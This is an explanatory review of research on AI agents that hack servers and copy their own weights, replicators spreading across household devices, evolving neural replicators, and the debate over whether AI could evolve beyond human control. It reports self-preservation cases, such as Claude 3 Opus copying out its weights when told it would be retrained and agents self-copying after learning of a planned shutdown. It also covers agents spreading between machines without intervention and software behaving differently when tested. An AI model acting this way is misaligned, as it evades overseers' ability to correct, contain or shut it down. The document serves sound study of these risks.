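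The difference between the last two columns matters most for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused 77 of 124 requests. Getting a copy to run was often harder than getting into the server. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 attempts it did not refuse, but only 6 of the copies it installed ever responded.

A copy that answers requests may still be unable to copy itself. To test this, the researchers took successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and gave them new servers to copy themselves to. These copies succeeded in 9% of attempts, and the next generation in 6%, excluding refusals. The servers differed, so the decline does not show that the copies were getting worse.

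The researchers also ran a replication chain across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent and its copies spread to the other three machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

For a population of such agents to grow, each copy has to make more than one working copy on average before someone shuts it down. At a success rate of 6%, one working copy takes about 17 attempts. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take about 8 to 17 hours if failed attempts take as long. That much time is not an obvious barrier. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with large enough GPUs. They told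 the agents where to find each server, so they did not test this.

### Reservations about the tests

Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* questioned how much Palisade's results mean in practice. The researchers had told the models to replicate and had chosen weak targets. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about models spreading on their own. Others pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious. Hintze agrees that the size of current models would make secret copying easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

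Air and colleagues acknowledge that real servers have defences that theirs lacked. But they argue that large transfers are routine among machines that run AI models, and that capable models are getting smaller. They say their main contribution concerns what happens after an agent gets into a server.

Both sides can be right. Palisade showed that some agents can copy themselves when conditions are favourable. The critics doubt that such conditions are common elsewhere, and a test on prepared servers can't show whether they are.

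The tests also provide little evidence about whether agents would copy themselves without an instruction. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which an agent did so after learning, during an unrelated task, that people planned to shut it down. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. These results suggest that particular situations can prompt self-copying, which is consistent with AISI finding no spontaneous attempts.

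### Small models on household devices

If models that can replicate become small enough, they will no longer need servers with large GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October. They tested separately whether cheap devices could run a model and whether a model could spread between devices.

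The first test ran Google's Gemma4-26B across 15 connected Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes more than eight minutes. In another evaluation, an agent with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

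For the second test, the researchers used a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that the researchers ran GLM-5.2 on its own server because it would not fit on a TV box, and that it put a small Llama model on each device.

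The model that could spread was too large for the devices, and the smaller models that fit could not spread reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports a stronger forecast, that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by then. The researchers had made it trivial to get into each device, and they call the results an upper limit on success in the real world. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an autonomous system spreading through real household devices.

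Vulnerable devices are common. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million, mostly Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman warn that an AI replicator on such devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central server, though the number of copies might take days to double.

Whether people could contain it depends on that doubling time. When internet providers quarantined customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, an earlier piece of malware, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days. Suppose that they could remove AI replicators at the same rate, and that the replicators would otherwise double every *d* days. After 14 days, their number would be multiplied by:

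2^(14/d) × 0.08

If the agents doubled every three days, there would be about twice as many after two weeks despite the quarantine. If they doubled every five days, their number would fall by almost half. It would stay level at a doubling time of just under four days.

### What counts as a copy

An agent that copies itself because someone told it to is still replicating itself, since self-replication depends on what makes the copy, not why. But the agent may also have to copy the instruction, because a new copy without a prompt would wait for someone to give it a task. In most of Palisade's experiments, the researchers' program started each new generation. In the four-machine chain, each agent passed on the prompt along with the weights and scaffold, so the copies could continue without help.

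The closed models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen's weights and scaffold instead. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes this as simulated replication. In von Neumann's terms, each closed model was a constructor that received the description of another machine.

When Opus 4.6 installs Qwen, it copies Qwen rather than itself. Qwen is then a replicator, but it depends on Opus to copy it, much as a virus depends on a cell. The 81% success rate therefore measures how well Opus can install a model, not how well it can replicate itself. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models might achieve once they become as capable. GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself in Anthropic's test either, because it installed a different, smaller model.

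Pan and colleagues left closed models out of their study because their definition of self-replication requires a copy that can work independently. An agent could copy the scaffold that sends messages to GPT, but if OpenAI switched off its server, the original and the copy would both stop.

A looser definition would accept a copied scaffold. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that agents such as OpenClaw consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files, which tell a language model how to behave. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. If the "self" is the set of text files, such an agent can copy itself without touching any weights, and the language model is part of its environment, as Python is for a quine. This fits the definition of self-replication, though the agent relies on its environment for much of the process, and the environment's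 owner can withdraw access.

The commenter who criticised the first Fudan study raised the opposite problem, that people could also call an ordinary computer virus self-replicating AI if it carried a language model. The virus would do the copying, and the model would merely be copied along with it, like part D in von Neumann's machine. The Fudan and Palisade agents differ because the model itself directs the copying.

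### More copies, but not better ones

The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and business leaders endorsed in 2017, name self-improvement and self-replication separately. They call for strict controls on AI systems designed to do either in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity.

Exact copies of a weight file are no better than the original, and because they are identical, selection has nothing to act on. The success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 because Anthropic trained new models, not because old ones replicated. In the Fudan study, too, the models that copied themselves were generally the more capable ones. In these cases, improvement directed by people made replication possible.

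Copies can still differ in parts other than their weights. Air and colleagues found that their agents gave each copy different start-up scripts and settings. An agent could also pass on notes or tools, as the hyperagents did when they wrote notes for later versions. Selection could act on these differences if they were inherited and affected how often an agent was copied. Hintze suggests, but did not test, having an agent copy its weights and then train the copy on a collection of texts that the agent has inherited and altered. None of this happened in Palisade's four-machine chain, where the last copy had the same weights and prompt as the first agent.

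## Language models that reproduce with mutations

Exact copies can't evolve, so Hintze looked for ways a language model could reproduce with errors that its descendants inherit. He tried three: a text that trains each new model from scratch, a program that copies a model's weights with small random changes, and a model that writes practice material to train its offspring. The first two used very small models, and the third used a real language model.

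Hintze, the sole author, posted this work as a preprint on 20 November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 helped him write the first replicators, run the experiments and analyse the data, and he says he reviewed all of this. The preprint includes the full ancestral programs, but he will release the rest of the code only after a journal accepts the paper, so other researchers can't yet repeat the experiments exactly.

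### A text that trains its own reader

The small models have between about ten thousand and a million weights and can't hold a conversation. Each one learns a single text, a Python program a few thousand bytes long, which Hintze calls its genome. Hintze's sandbox, the box, takes the genome through four steps:

1. It runs the genome, which writes a second program, the trainer.
2. It runs the trainer on the genome. The trainer builds a network with random weights and trains it to predict each byte of the genome from the bytes before it.
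3. It prompts the trained model with "Let there be life!" and records what the model writes. This output is the offspring's genome.
4. It runs the new genome, and the cycle starts again.

The genome is both a program to run and a text to learn, which is von Neumann's double use of a description. The model samples each byte from its learned probabilities, so it occasionally writes a wrong one. The next model trains on the text containing that byte and learns the error, which is then inherited as a mutation.

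If each byte has the same chance *e* of being wrong, a genome of L bytes comes out perfect with probability:

f = (1 − e)^L

In Hintze's population experiment, the first genome had 2,750 bytes and produced exact copies 5.5% of the time. By this formula, its model made about one error per 950 bytes.

The box provides the processor, Python, a standard neural-network library, the prompt and the sampling procedure, but no internet access. The genome supplies the network's design and the program that trains it, so it contains more of the copying machinery than an earlier replicator, *Neural Network Quine* (2018), a network trained to output its own weights. Schmidgall (2021) objects in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* that such a network relies on outside machinery to train it and make the copy.

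Text can also replicate without training a model. *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, by Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, describes prompts that make a language model respond with nearly the same prompt. The prompt is the replicator and the language model is its environment, whereas each of Hintze's genomes builds the model that writes the next genome.

### A population on a fixed budget

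Hintze wanted to see whether selection could improve a replicator, so he started with one that copied itself badly. Its network learned too slowly to memorise the whole genome reliably. He also added genes, 48 lines of simple arithmetic that together set the network's size and how it trains. A small decoder skips any gene it can't read, so an error in a gene changes the training slightly instead of crashing the program.

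In each generation, every organism gets a budget B of 40 units of computing, where one unit is a trillion arithmetic operations. Training its own model costs C, and each offspring costs R = 1. The number of offspring is the whole number of times that R fits into what remains:

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

Training the ancestor used 15.6 units, which left 24.4, enough for 24 offspring. On average, 5.5% of these were exact copies, or about 1.3 per ancestor (24 × 0.055). The box drew the next 100 organisms at random from all the offspring, so sterile offspring were as likely to get a place as fertile ones.

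A lineage can last only if each parent leaves, on average, more than one offspring that can reproduce. If the ancestor had been able to produce only 18 offspring, an average of 0.99 would have been exact copies, and a lineage that relied on them would have shrunk. An average of exactly one is also too low, because the number varies by chance and the lineage ends if a generation leaves no offspring that can reproduce. Even at an average of 1.3, the exact copies descended from a single ancestor have about a 54% chance of eventually dying out, if each one reproduces independently.

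A population of 100 is safer, but at first it was barely large enough. Of 100 offspring drawn at random, only five or six would be exact copies. Some inexact copies also work, and Hintze found 7 to 12 viable organisms in each of generations 1 to 3. Even 7 organisms with 24 offspring each produce 168, which is enough to fill the next generation.

Two mutations then changed the population. Each deleted a line break between two genes, which made both unreadable:

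| Generation | Organism | Training cost | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | First mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | Both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation removed a gene that subtracted 1 from the network's width and another that reduced the number of training steps. The wider network took more computation to train, so the mutant had three fewer offspring than its ancestor, but six times as many were exact copies. The second mutation removed a gene that lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The network then learned faster, and training took less computation and became more accurate.

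By generation 16, all 88 viable organisms carried both mutations, and 92% of their offspring were exact copies. The population, including the 12 organisms that couldn't reproduce, averaged about 20 exact copies per organism, up from about 1 at the start. The error rate had fallen to about one error per 33,000 bytes.

This was a single population, and a memory fault wiped out the offspring of 39 organisms in its first generation. But the two mutations gave such a large advantage that luck probably doesn't explain their spread. As in Tierra, the programs became better at copying themselves and did nothing else.

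### Selection for speed alone

In an earlier run, Hintze let organisms reproduce in proportion to their speed, 1/C, whether or not their offspring worked. Eventually a mutation destroyed one organism's genes, and its model barely trained. With so little training, its C was close to zero and its speed was very high. If one organism has a C of 0.001 and 99 others each have a C of 15, the first has a speed of 1,000 and the others have a combined speed of 6.6.

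The mutant took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. An organism could count as successful under this rule even if its offspring couldn't replicate, because the rule measured only the resources used in training, not the result.

Schmidgall had selected for speed without this problem. Each program trained a small network to write out the program's code, and could reproduce only after the network had done so correctly. A program that skipped its training would therefore have left no offspring. Each program that succeeded launched two offspring, with random changes to the learning rate and the size of the network. Only 16 programs could run at a time. Over a run of 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41.

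Schmidgall's result is also independent evidence that neural networks can reproduce and improve by natural selection. But his mutations were more limited than Hintze's, because his program was designed to mutate a few settings and leave the rest of the code unchanged.

### One task learned, everything else drifting

Hintze next had the genomes carry something besides their own code. Following populations for hundreds of generations would have taken too many resources, so he followed single lineages, in which the best offspring tested at each step replaced its parent.

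One lineage had to evolve a controller for a simple game. A block falls towards an agent, which should catch it if it is two cells wide and avoid it if it is four. The agent has four sensors with a gap in the middle, so it can't tell the two sizes apart from a single reading and has to remember earlier ones. Its controller is a table of 64 letters, one for each combination of what it senses and remembers. Each letter gives one of 12 responses.

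There are 12⁶⁴, or about 10⁶⁹, such tables. A random one handles about 47% of the 80 test cases correctly, and the best table that doesn't use memory handles 77.5%. With 20 offspring tried per step, the lineage passed 77.5% within 8 steps and reached a perfect score at step 107. The final controller scored 50% with its memory switched off.

Ordinary sampling errors would probably have been too slow for this, because a model that has memorised its genome rarely changes the controller, and most changes elsewhere damage the code. The ancestor therefore contained what Hintze calls a self-mutator, which trained the model on eight versions of the genome, each with about 1 in 16 of the controller's letters replaced at random. The model learned to vary the controller's 64 letters and copy the rest accurately. On average, 16 of an organism's 20 offspring matched it everywhere outside the controller.

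The language model copied and varied the controllers, but the box selected among them by scoring them on a game that Hintze had chosen. When he ran the same search on the 64 letters alone, using an ordinary program to mutate them, adaptation was about as fast. Self-replication was compatible with learning the task but gave no advantage. Similarly, programs in the Z80 soups solved more tasks when the simulator copied them than when they copied themselves.

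Two other lineages carried text that made no difference to an organism's success. Selection in both favoured accurate and cheap copying:

- *A short story.* After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and some of its words, and deletions had shortened it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Meanwhile, the cost of a copy fell from 60 units to 0.0026, and the network lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate one piece of text to another. A network can recite a fixed text without it, by storing which byte belongs at each position.
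- *A hundred facts.* The ancestor could answer questions on all of them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. This lineage found no beneficial mutation at all.

Even the copying machinery drifted when selection did not act on it. In the game-playing lineage, an early mutation doubled the resources needed for each copy without affecting the score. At step 97 the self-mutator mutated and could no longer write three of the 12 letters. The controller still reached a perfect score ten steps later, but the lineage had lost some of its ability to adapt.

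Each of these results comes from one lineage, so they show what can happen but not how often. The drift is the least surprising part, because nothing in the set-up corrected errors in text that didn't affect reproduction.

### Weights as the genome

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of compute, which an agent can avoid by copying its weight file instead. Hintze tested whether such copying could lead to evolution if the copies contained random changes.

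In these experiments, offspring inherit weights instead of text. The model writes a program that copies the model's weights, alters a few at random and saves the result. An error in the program can affect how it builds that one offspring, but its text isn't passed on. The program also contains a controller for the block-catching game. Each extra test case the controller handles correctly makes an organism 20% more likely to be chosen as a parent.

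Each model had 10,761 weights. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The original controller was right 50% of the time. About 90% of organisms could reproduce in the early generations.

| Chance that a weight changes | Weights changed per offspring, on average | Final accuracy, on average | Organisms still able to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
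| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | Most populations died out |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 60% | 61% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 75% |

The controllers improved a little and then stalled, with the best population reaching a score of 77%. Meanwhile, more and more organisms lost the ability to reproduce. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Biologists call this mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

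The main difference from the successful lineage was where the mutations fell. Each model had to write 2,030 bytes, of which 1,430 were code, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the code. The self-mutator had varied only the controller, where an error could lower the score but not stop the organism from reproducing.

In twelve populations at the highest mutation rate, by contrast, almost all the viable organisms wrote `#0` in the middle of the line that was supposed to alter the weights. Python ignored everything after the `#`, as it does in the quine, so the program copied the weights unchanged. This change arose independently in each population.

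Hintze then tried to prevent it by barring any organism identical to its parent from reproducing. He ran 80 more populations under this rule, and all died out.

These experiments have better statistical support than the single lineages because the main set had 400 populations. But they tested only one game and one way of mutating weights, in networks far smaller than any useful language model.

### Why accurate copying can end evolution

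The populations that switched off mutation are an extreme case of selection for accurate copying.

If 10% of a mutating organism's offspring are sterile, a rival with an equally good controller that never mutates will multiply faster by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation. After 50 generations, the rival's numbers will have grown almost 200-fold relative to the mutator's.

The mutator does better if it finds an improvement, because one extra correct test case brings 20% more offspring, which outweighs the 10% loss. But it suffers the loss in every generation and gains only when it finds an improvement. Selection therefore tends to favor accurate copying once improvements become rare, which is also when a population most needs new variants to make further progress.

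Chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep this process from eliminating mutation in organisms, but changing two characters was enough to turn mutation off in Hintze's programs.

People who design replicators can have the same effect. Two of the seven working genomes that other AI models wrote for Hintze multiplied the model's scores for each possible byte before it chose one, which made it almost certain to choose the most likely byte. This was sensible because Hintze had asked for exact copies, but it leaves very little variation.

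Hintze concludes that evolution in such replicators may limit itself. His argument is strong for the conditions in his experiments, a fixed environment where improvements are hard to find. If the environment kept changing, an exact copier would lose its advantage whenever its design stopped working, provided that some mutating rivals had survived until then.

The argument also weakens when mutations occur only in parts where they do little damage. Hintze's self-mutator shows that such a replicator can adapt, but he designed it and selected only for the game score. He didn't test whether selection would preserve a self-mutator in a competing population. Once the controller was perfect, offspring that mutated it less would probably have done better.

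Mutation rates had already evolved in a larger experiment. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained networks to copy a 100-bit genotype and recognise handwritten digits. A network's accuracy on the digits determined its expected number of offspring, and the errors it made in copying the genotype became the offspring's mutations. A separate network translated each genotype into the code for an offspring.

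One inherited setting, α, determined how training divided its effort:

total error = α × (error in recognising digits) + (1 − α) × (error in copying)

A lower α shifts emphasis from the digit task to accurate copying. A network therefore gives up some accuracy on one task to improve on the other, and *Neural Network Quine* reports a similar trade-off between copying and a second task. Shvartzman and Ram saw the networks adapt and the mutation rate evolve over 6,000 generations in a population of 1,000. Selection can favor imperfect copying when there is such a trade-off, but copying a weight file involves no comparable one.

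### Teaching a real language model

The small models learn their own genomes and little else. A useful language model contains far more knowledge than it could write in a genome, so Hintze tested whether a parent could pass on its knowledge by teaching. He used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights. It was too small to write a replicator on its own, so he trained it to output one that he supplied.

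When the box runs this genome, it has the parent write a large collection of text. It then trains a child network, which starts with random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next word. The child also trains occasionally on the genome, so that it can reproduce in turn.

Children that had trained on enough text copied the genome well. With 2 billion tokens, 13 of 16 test offspring were viable and 11 were exact. They inherited much less of the parent's knowledge:

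| Test | Parent | Child after 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Facts answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that succeeded | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium programming tasks that succeeded | 64% | 14% |

Hintze also used seven standard benchmarks and measured how much of the parent's lead over guessing the child had kept:

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

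If guessing scores 25%, the parent scores 65% and the child scores 45%, the child recovers 20 of the parent's 40 points above guessing, or 50%. Average recovery was 36%. The fitted curve levels off at about 41% however much text the child gets, but a straight line fits the results equally well, so more training might help more than the curve suggests.

The child kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about than of other facts, and it agreed with its parent less on text unlike anything the parent tended to write. If the child then trained a child of its own, Hintze expects that model to lose even more. Other researchers have found that models trained for several generations on one another's output gradually lose whatever is rare in it.

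He measured only the first generation in detail. One child produced a genome that was used to train a grandchild, but the genome specified only 100 million tokens of training, and the grandchild had no viable offspring. The experiment shows that a real model can pass on a working genome, but not that a lineage of such models can continue.

Computing time is another obstacle. Training a child on 2 billion tokens takes about three days on a powerful home graphics card. Hintze estimates that training one on 10 billion would take up to 16 days, and that training 100 of them would take about four and a half years on one card. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the child model, so a model large enough to write a replicator would take too much computation to copy this way.

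### Inheriting what a model has learned

Hintze's untested proposal would combine easy copying with useful variation. A model would copy its weights and then fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on a collection of texts that the parent model had inherited and altered. A poor choice of text might make the offspring slightly worse at something without destroying its ability to reproduce.

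He calls this Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on changes they acquire during their lives. In the modern version of Darwin's theory, changes arise regardless of whether they will help, and offspring mostly don't inherit what their parents learned. A language model could easily pass on what it has learned, because that learning is stored in the file it copies.

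Hintze contrasts this kind of change with Darwinian evolution, but the two can occur together. The three conditions for evolution don't depend on where the variation comes from. If models acquired different changes, passed them on, and left different numbers of copies as a result, the population would still evolve. A single model that kept fine-tuning its successors without competition would be a case of self-improvement.

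Models can already make some changes of this kind. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

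A copy of the edited file would inherit that gain. But every session began from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that gains accumulate from one edit to the next. It covered only one family of models, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the experiment by 26 November.

In one set of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. If most attempted changes are harmful, a lineage that stops changing will do better than one that passes on every change, as in the populations that switched off mutation. A model that tests each change and discards the bad ones avoids much of this harm, but the tests take computing power.

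Agents can also inherit what earlier agents learned, without any change to their weights. In Zhou and Freeman's study of small models, agents using Qwen3.5-9B read notes that their predecessors had left. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the agents' success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

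## The dispute over whether AI systems will start to evolve on their own

AI agents can already copy themselves, change their own code or weights, and leave notes that help later agents. So far they have mostly done these things in separate experiments that people set up. In April 2026 the journal *PNAS* published *Evolvable AI*, in which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued that AI may soon evolve in ways people can't control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July that AI is domesticated, because people still decide which systems to keep and develop.

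### The argument for evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reason roughly as follows:

1. Evolution does not need genes or cells. It needs information that gets copied with changes, some of which affect how often it gets copied.
2. AI already has these ingredients. Developers copy models, alter the copies, and go on working with the versions that do best.
3. The outcome depends on who selects. A breeder sets the goals and controls reproduction. In an ecosystem nobody sets the goals, and whatever spreads best becomes common.
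4. Selection in an ecosystem reliably favours selfish traits such as cheating and deception, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example.
5. AI research is moving from breeding towards an ecosystem.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) agrees that modern AI already meets the conditions for evolution. But in most of the examples an outer loop does the copying, as it did for the bus timetables. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, for instance, vary the instructions given to language models and keep those that score best on tests that developers choose.

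Digital evolution provides good support for the fourth step, which does not require intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. Evolvable AI could therefore be dangerous long before it matched people in general ability, for example by using up resources that people need.

Boudry disputes the last step. The evidence for that step includes the Darwin Gödel Machine and the replication tasks in RepliBench. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper acknowledged that such systems mostly stay in sandboxes under human supervision and that known agents could not fully replicate themselves.

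### Why breeders might lose control

Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this is a poor guide to AI, because farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow to escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI system to deceive them or get round their controls.

The three authors also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction will favour the variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They therefore want people to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their proposals include human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, records of where each modification to a model came from, and routine tests for deception.

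Imperfect control is still much better than none. Suppose that an escaped agent makes *m* working copies on average before someone removes it, and that each copy does the same. If *m* is below 1, the lineage will die out after producing an average total of:

m + m² + m³ + … = m / (1 − m)

Suppose also that one copy in 100 has a change that lets it spread faster than people can remove it:

| Working copies per agent (m) | Total copies before the lineage dies out | Expected number with the change |
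|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 |

Cutting the average number of copies each system makes from nearly 1 to 0.5 reduces the expected number of dangerous variants about a hundredfold. The number of escapes matters as well, because a hundred separate escapes at 0.5 would bring the expected number of dangerous variants back to where it was.

### Faster evolution and a major transition

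Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that AI could evolve faster than organisms do, partly because copies could inherit what an AI system has learned, as in Hintze's Lamarckian proposal. A language model might also work out which ability it lacks, then find and install public code that provides it, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other species. A language model can write the EQU function in one line, whereas many of Avida's populations failed to evolve it.

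This would speed up evolution only if an agent could tell which changes help it reproduce, or had the resources to test them. Agents that edit their own weights or code already make many harmful changes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed the idea of major transitions in a 1995 book about the rare events that changed what reproduces or how information passes from one generation to the next. One example is the origin of complex cells, in which one microbe came to live inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Mitochondria can no longer live alone. They reproduce inside the cell and pass to its offspring, so selection acts on the whole cell.

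The paper points to similar signs in AI. Developers can merge what different models have learned, which changes how AI systems inherit traits, and teams of agents have begun to work as units. But the paper acknowledges that AI systems do not yet maintain themselves or undergo open-ended Darwinian evolution. Open Forum adds that growing complexity and reorganisation also happen in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. A team of agents resembles a complex cell only if it reproduces as a whole, and cooperation alone does not achieve that.

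Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose a different transition, in which people and AI become a single "evolutionary individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the merger that produced complex cells. People and AI would have to reproduce together, which *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* suggests could happen if parents copied the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. In a later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey notes that today's language models have not yet reached this point. Companies retrain and update them, but the models do not reproduce, so they can change the conditions in which people evolve without forming a new individual with people.

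### Boudry's case that AI is domesticated

Boudry's letter to *PNAS* condenses his May essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he agrees that natural selection can work on software and that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous. He expects some to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them, but he denies that current techniques are bringing this close.

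His main argument is that people select for helpful and obedient AI, because companies, customers and regulators want it and developers retrain models that deceive people. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits this pattern because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have descendants. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, calls such evolution "domestication". They argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more intelligent planning directs it.

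That argument has a gap, because the planner need not be human. An agent that chose its own modifications would also direct its evolution intelligently, but this would protect people only if the agent shared their aims or they could overrule it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that nobody controls all the copying of open-weight models. Hobbyists, businesses and criminals each adapt them for their own purposes, which they thought looked more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan. Because such breeders have different goals, he thinks they are less likely to produce one dominant, selfish type. A criminal who adapts a model for attacks is also a breeder, and the harm comes from the criminal's aims, not from blind evolution.

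He also points out that decades of selection for better chess programs have not made them harder to control, which shows that greater ability does not always bring a tendency to escape control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and operates computers could interfere with its own supervision.

Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, reports that domestication often makes organisms less able to survive in the wild, but many do so anyway. Boudry expects feral AI to lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. That history is only partly reassuring. People write most new viruses, so it shows much more about how well defenders cope with human attackers than about how they would cope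 with programs that evolve by themselves.

### Selection in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a market, rather than one breeder's judgement, determines which AI agents survive. Neither side's analogies show this. Each population had 20 agents, which all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.

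In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the simulator replaced it with a new one. The same model created the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory.

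The researchers compared two markets:

- *Accuracy market.* A wrong answer costs 500 units. An agent that is right a fraction *a* of the time gains 100 − 500(1 − a) units per round on average, so it has to be right 80% of the time to break even.
- *Token market.* Wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent writes costs 1 unit. An agent breaks even if it writes 100 tokens per answer.

They also ran a neutral version with no money, in which the simulator replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. These are the averages over ten runs of each version:

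| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although nothing in that market penalised accuracy. Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, so selection for short answers also favoured agents that got more answers wrong. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all the agents. The rewriting itself is unlikely to have caused the collapse, because accuracy tended to rise in the neutral runs, although not significantly.

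This supports the view that competition can produce traits that nobody wants, even when people set the rules. It is weaker evidence that AI is escaping its breeders, because an outer loop did all the copying and the researchers chose a task in which they already knew that writing less would reduce accuracy. Boudry could also reply that real customers would stop paying for wrong answers, though that would correct only the faults customers can see.

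### The exchange after Boudry's letter

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can fail because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that deception could give AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain further abilities. They cite the Fudan and Palisade tests as evidence that agents can already copy themselves. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They want regulation before the evidence is conclusive because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society.

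Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history and still domesticated dogs. But software, unlike a dog, can evolve to behave differently when it is being judged, without any intention to deceive. Some of the Z80 programs that Cicala and colleagues studied did not copy themselves while the simulator was testing their calculations, but did when it paired them with another program.

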